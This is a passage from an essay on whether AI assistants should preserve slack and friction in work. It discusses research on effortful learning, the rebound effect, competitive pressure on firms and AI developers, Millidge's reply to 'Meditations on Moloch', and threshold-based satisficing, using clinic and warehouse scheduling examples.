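The psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue in *Against frictionless AI* that moderate friction, which they define as the experience of difficulty while pursuing a goal, helps people learn and gives their achievements meaning. People who struggle to recall and reorganize information remember it better, and there is evidence that people who use AI acquire fewer skills and do worse once they lose its support. In one line of research, people found prose they had written themselves more meaningful than prose ChatGPT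 had helped them write. They also asked as much money for their own mediocre writing as for the more polished AI-assisted writing.

Some difficulty is beneficial but too much is harmful, an inverted U that slack also seems to follow in firms. Zohar and colleagues say their argument doesn't apply to washing machines, which remove tedious obstacles that teach people little, whereas AI can take over the intellectual work people learn from. They worry less about experienced people than about students, who may never build the skills that AI replaces.

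This claim is about effort, not slack. A warehouse worker who has to seal 600 packages an hour works hard with almost no slack, while a student who watches an AI write his essay has plenty of slack and makes almost no effort. Making tasks harder would take away time that could have been slack, and giving people free time doesn't make their tasks more instructive. Evidence that effort is good for people therefore can't show that an assistant should leave the nurses' half hour empty.

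Zohar and colleagues note that people say they prefer ease but rate lives of engaged effort as more desirable, which is another reason not to rely entirely on a survey. They also describe loneliness as a signal, like hunger, that prompts people to call a friend or accept an invitation. An AI companion that soothes loneliness may remove that prompt. An empty evening can be valuable partly because it is uncomfortable, and an assistant that fills every gap with something pleasant might leave its user with fewer friends.

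### Using efficiency to buy free time

An efficient clinic could give the time back in a better form. If the nurses worked through their half hour every day, they could go home two and a half hours early on Friday. More generally, if AI raised output per hour by 25 percent, people could produce in 32 hours what now takes 40. On this view, an assistant that protects scattered pauses preserves an inferior kind of slack.

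This objection is persuasive if employers let workers keep the time saved. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people might work 15 hours a week. Output per hour has risen greatly since then, but a full-time job in most rich countries still takes more than 30 hours a week. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of disappointment to the rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more instead of keeping output the same. The scientists who put most of the hours they saved back into research did much the same.

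AI may also save time on work that people would rather keep. O'Neill and colleagues compared how satisfying and meaningful people find 417 occupations with how exposed each one is to automation. With exposure estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs were the less satisfying ones. With estimates from 2023, which account for language models, that relationship weakened or reversed.

The nurses would lose their half hour immediately, but the free Friday afternoon would depend on a later decision by the manager. An assistant could propose both changes together, so that the manager would have to accept or reject them as a pair.

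### Competition

A firm that keeps slack may lose business to one that doesn't. In the proposed warehouse trial, 30 minutes of protected slack reduces output targets by 6.7 percent, which raises the labor cost of each package by 7.1 percent. If labor makes up half of a firm's costs, its total costs rise by about 3.6 percent. A firm with a 5 percent profit margin would still make money, but one with a 2 percent margin would lose money unless it raised its prices or its rested workers worked faster.

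AI developers compete too. If one company's assistant fills 95 percent of the available appointments and a rival's fills all of them, some clinics will switch to the rival. Slack that a developer adds without being asked can last only if customers like it or don't notice it, and hiding it from them would be wrong for the reasons already given.

Scott Alexander took this reasoning much further in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), where he argued that intense competition forces everyone to sacrifice whatever doesn't help them compete. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* records an AI researcher's reply from December 2025. Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight yet remain very diverse, because when one species spreads, others evolve to counter it. He argues that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats also came from competition,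 because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. He thinks slack mostly produces random drift, and that most ways of moving away from an optimum are bad.

The point about drift is reasonable for genes, which mutate at random, but nurses use a free half hour for things they already want to do. Millidge also says that competition produces cooperative values only under certain conditions, including roughly equal power, memory of past dealings, and ways to prevent cheating. A large employer has far more power than a single warehouse worker, so his own account gives little reason to expect competition to protect her breaks. Animals can't bargain, and people who cooperate well with one another have often treated them very badly.

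Another of his conditions is limited computing power. People follow general rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft, and Millidge suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI wouldn't need such rules. Breaks may have survived for a similar reason. A foreman who can't calculate how much work is lost to each pause may allow them all by custom, but software that can calculate the loss for every minute doesn't need the custom.

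Neither competition nor slack seems to produce good things reliably, because competition rewards whatever wins and slack lets people pursue whatever they already care about. Slack is more valuable where people have good uses for it that competition doesn't reward, as in Roy's factory, than in a protected monopoly whose managers want a quiet life.

### Thresholds in place of a maximum

O'Neill and colleagues doubt that AI developed by firms competing for growth will serve human well-being, and they want to replace maximization with satisficing. In their version, an outcome has to meet several thresholds at once, and doing well on one can't make up for falling short on another. This is more demanding than accepting the first option that is good enough. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's doughnut, whose inner ring marks the least people need and outer ring the most the environment can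 bear.

In the clinic, the thresholds might be a maximum two-week wait for an appointment, a balanced budget, and a shared half hour for the nurses. As with any floor, the system can't cut the half hour in a busy week, and here patients are also guaranteed a limit on their wait.

The method has trouble when the thresholds conflict. In the 480-minute shift, a manager can require 384 minutes of work and 96 minutes of slack, but if customers need 400 minutes of work, only 80 are left for slack, and no schedule meets both requirements. Someone then has to weigh slack against work to decide which requirement to relax, just as they would when setting a price on slack.

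O'Neill and colleagues say that it is harder to imagine a catastrophe if an AI's task is to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits than if its task is to maximize economic output. That is plausible, but the difficulty of imagining a catastrophe is weak evidence that the system is safe. Like other satisficers, it could become a maximizer if its designers rewarded it according to its probability of success. The paper argues for a change in economic policy and doesn't test an AI system that works this way.

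A firm that stops at enough can also lose to a rival that doesn't. O'Neill and colleagues accept this and propose deeper changes, including worker cooperatives, nonprofit AI laboratories and limits on the use of resources. A more modest remedy is a legal floor on slack for every firm in an industry, much as New York's pay standard applies to both Uber and Lyft. Firms in places without the floor would still have lower costs, which matters much more for a call center, which can move abroad, than for a clinic, whose patients live nearby.
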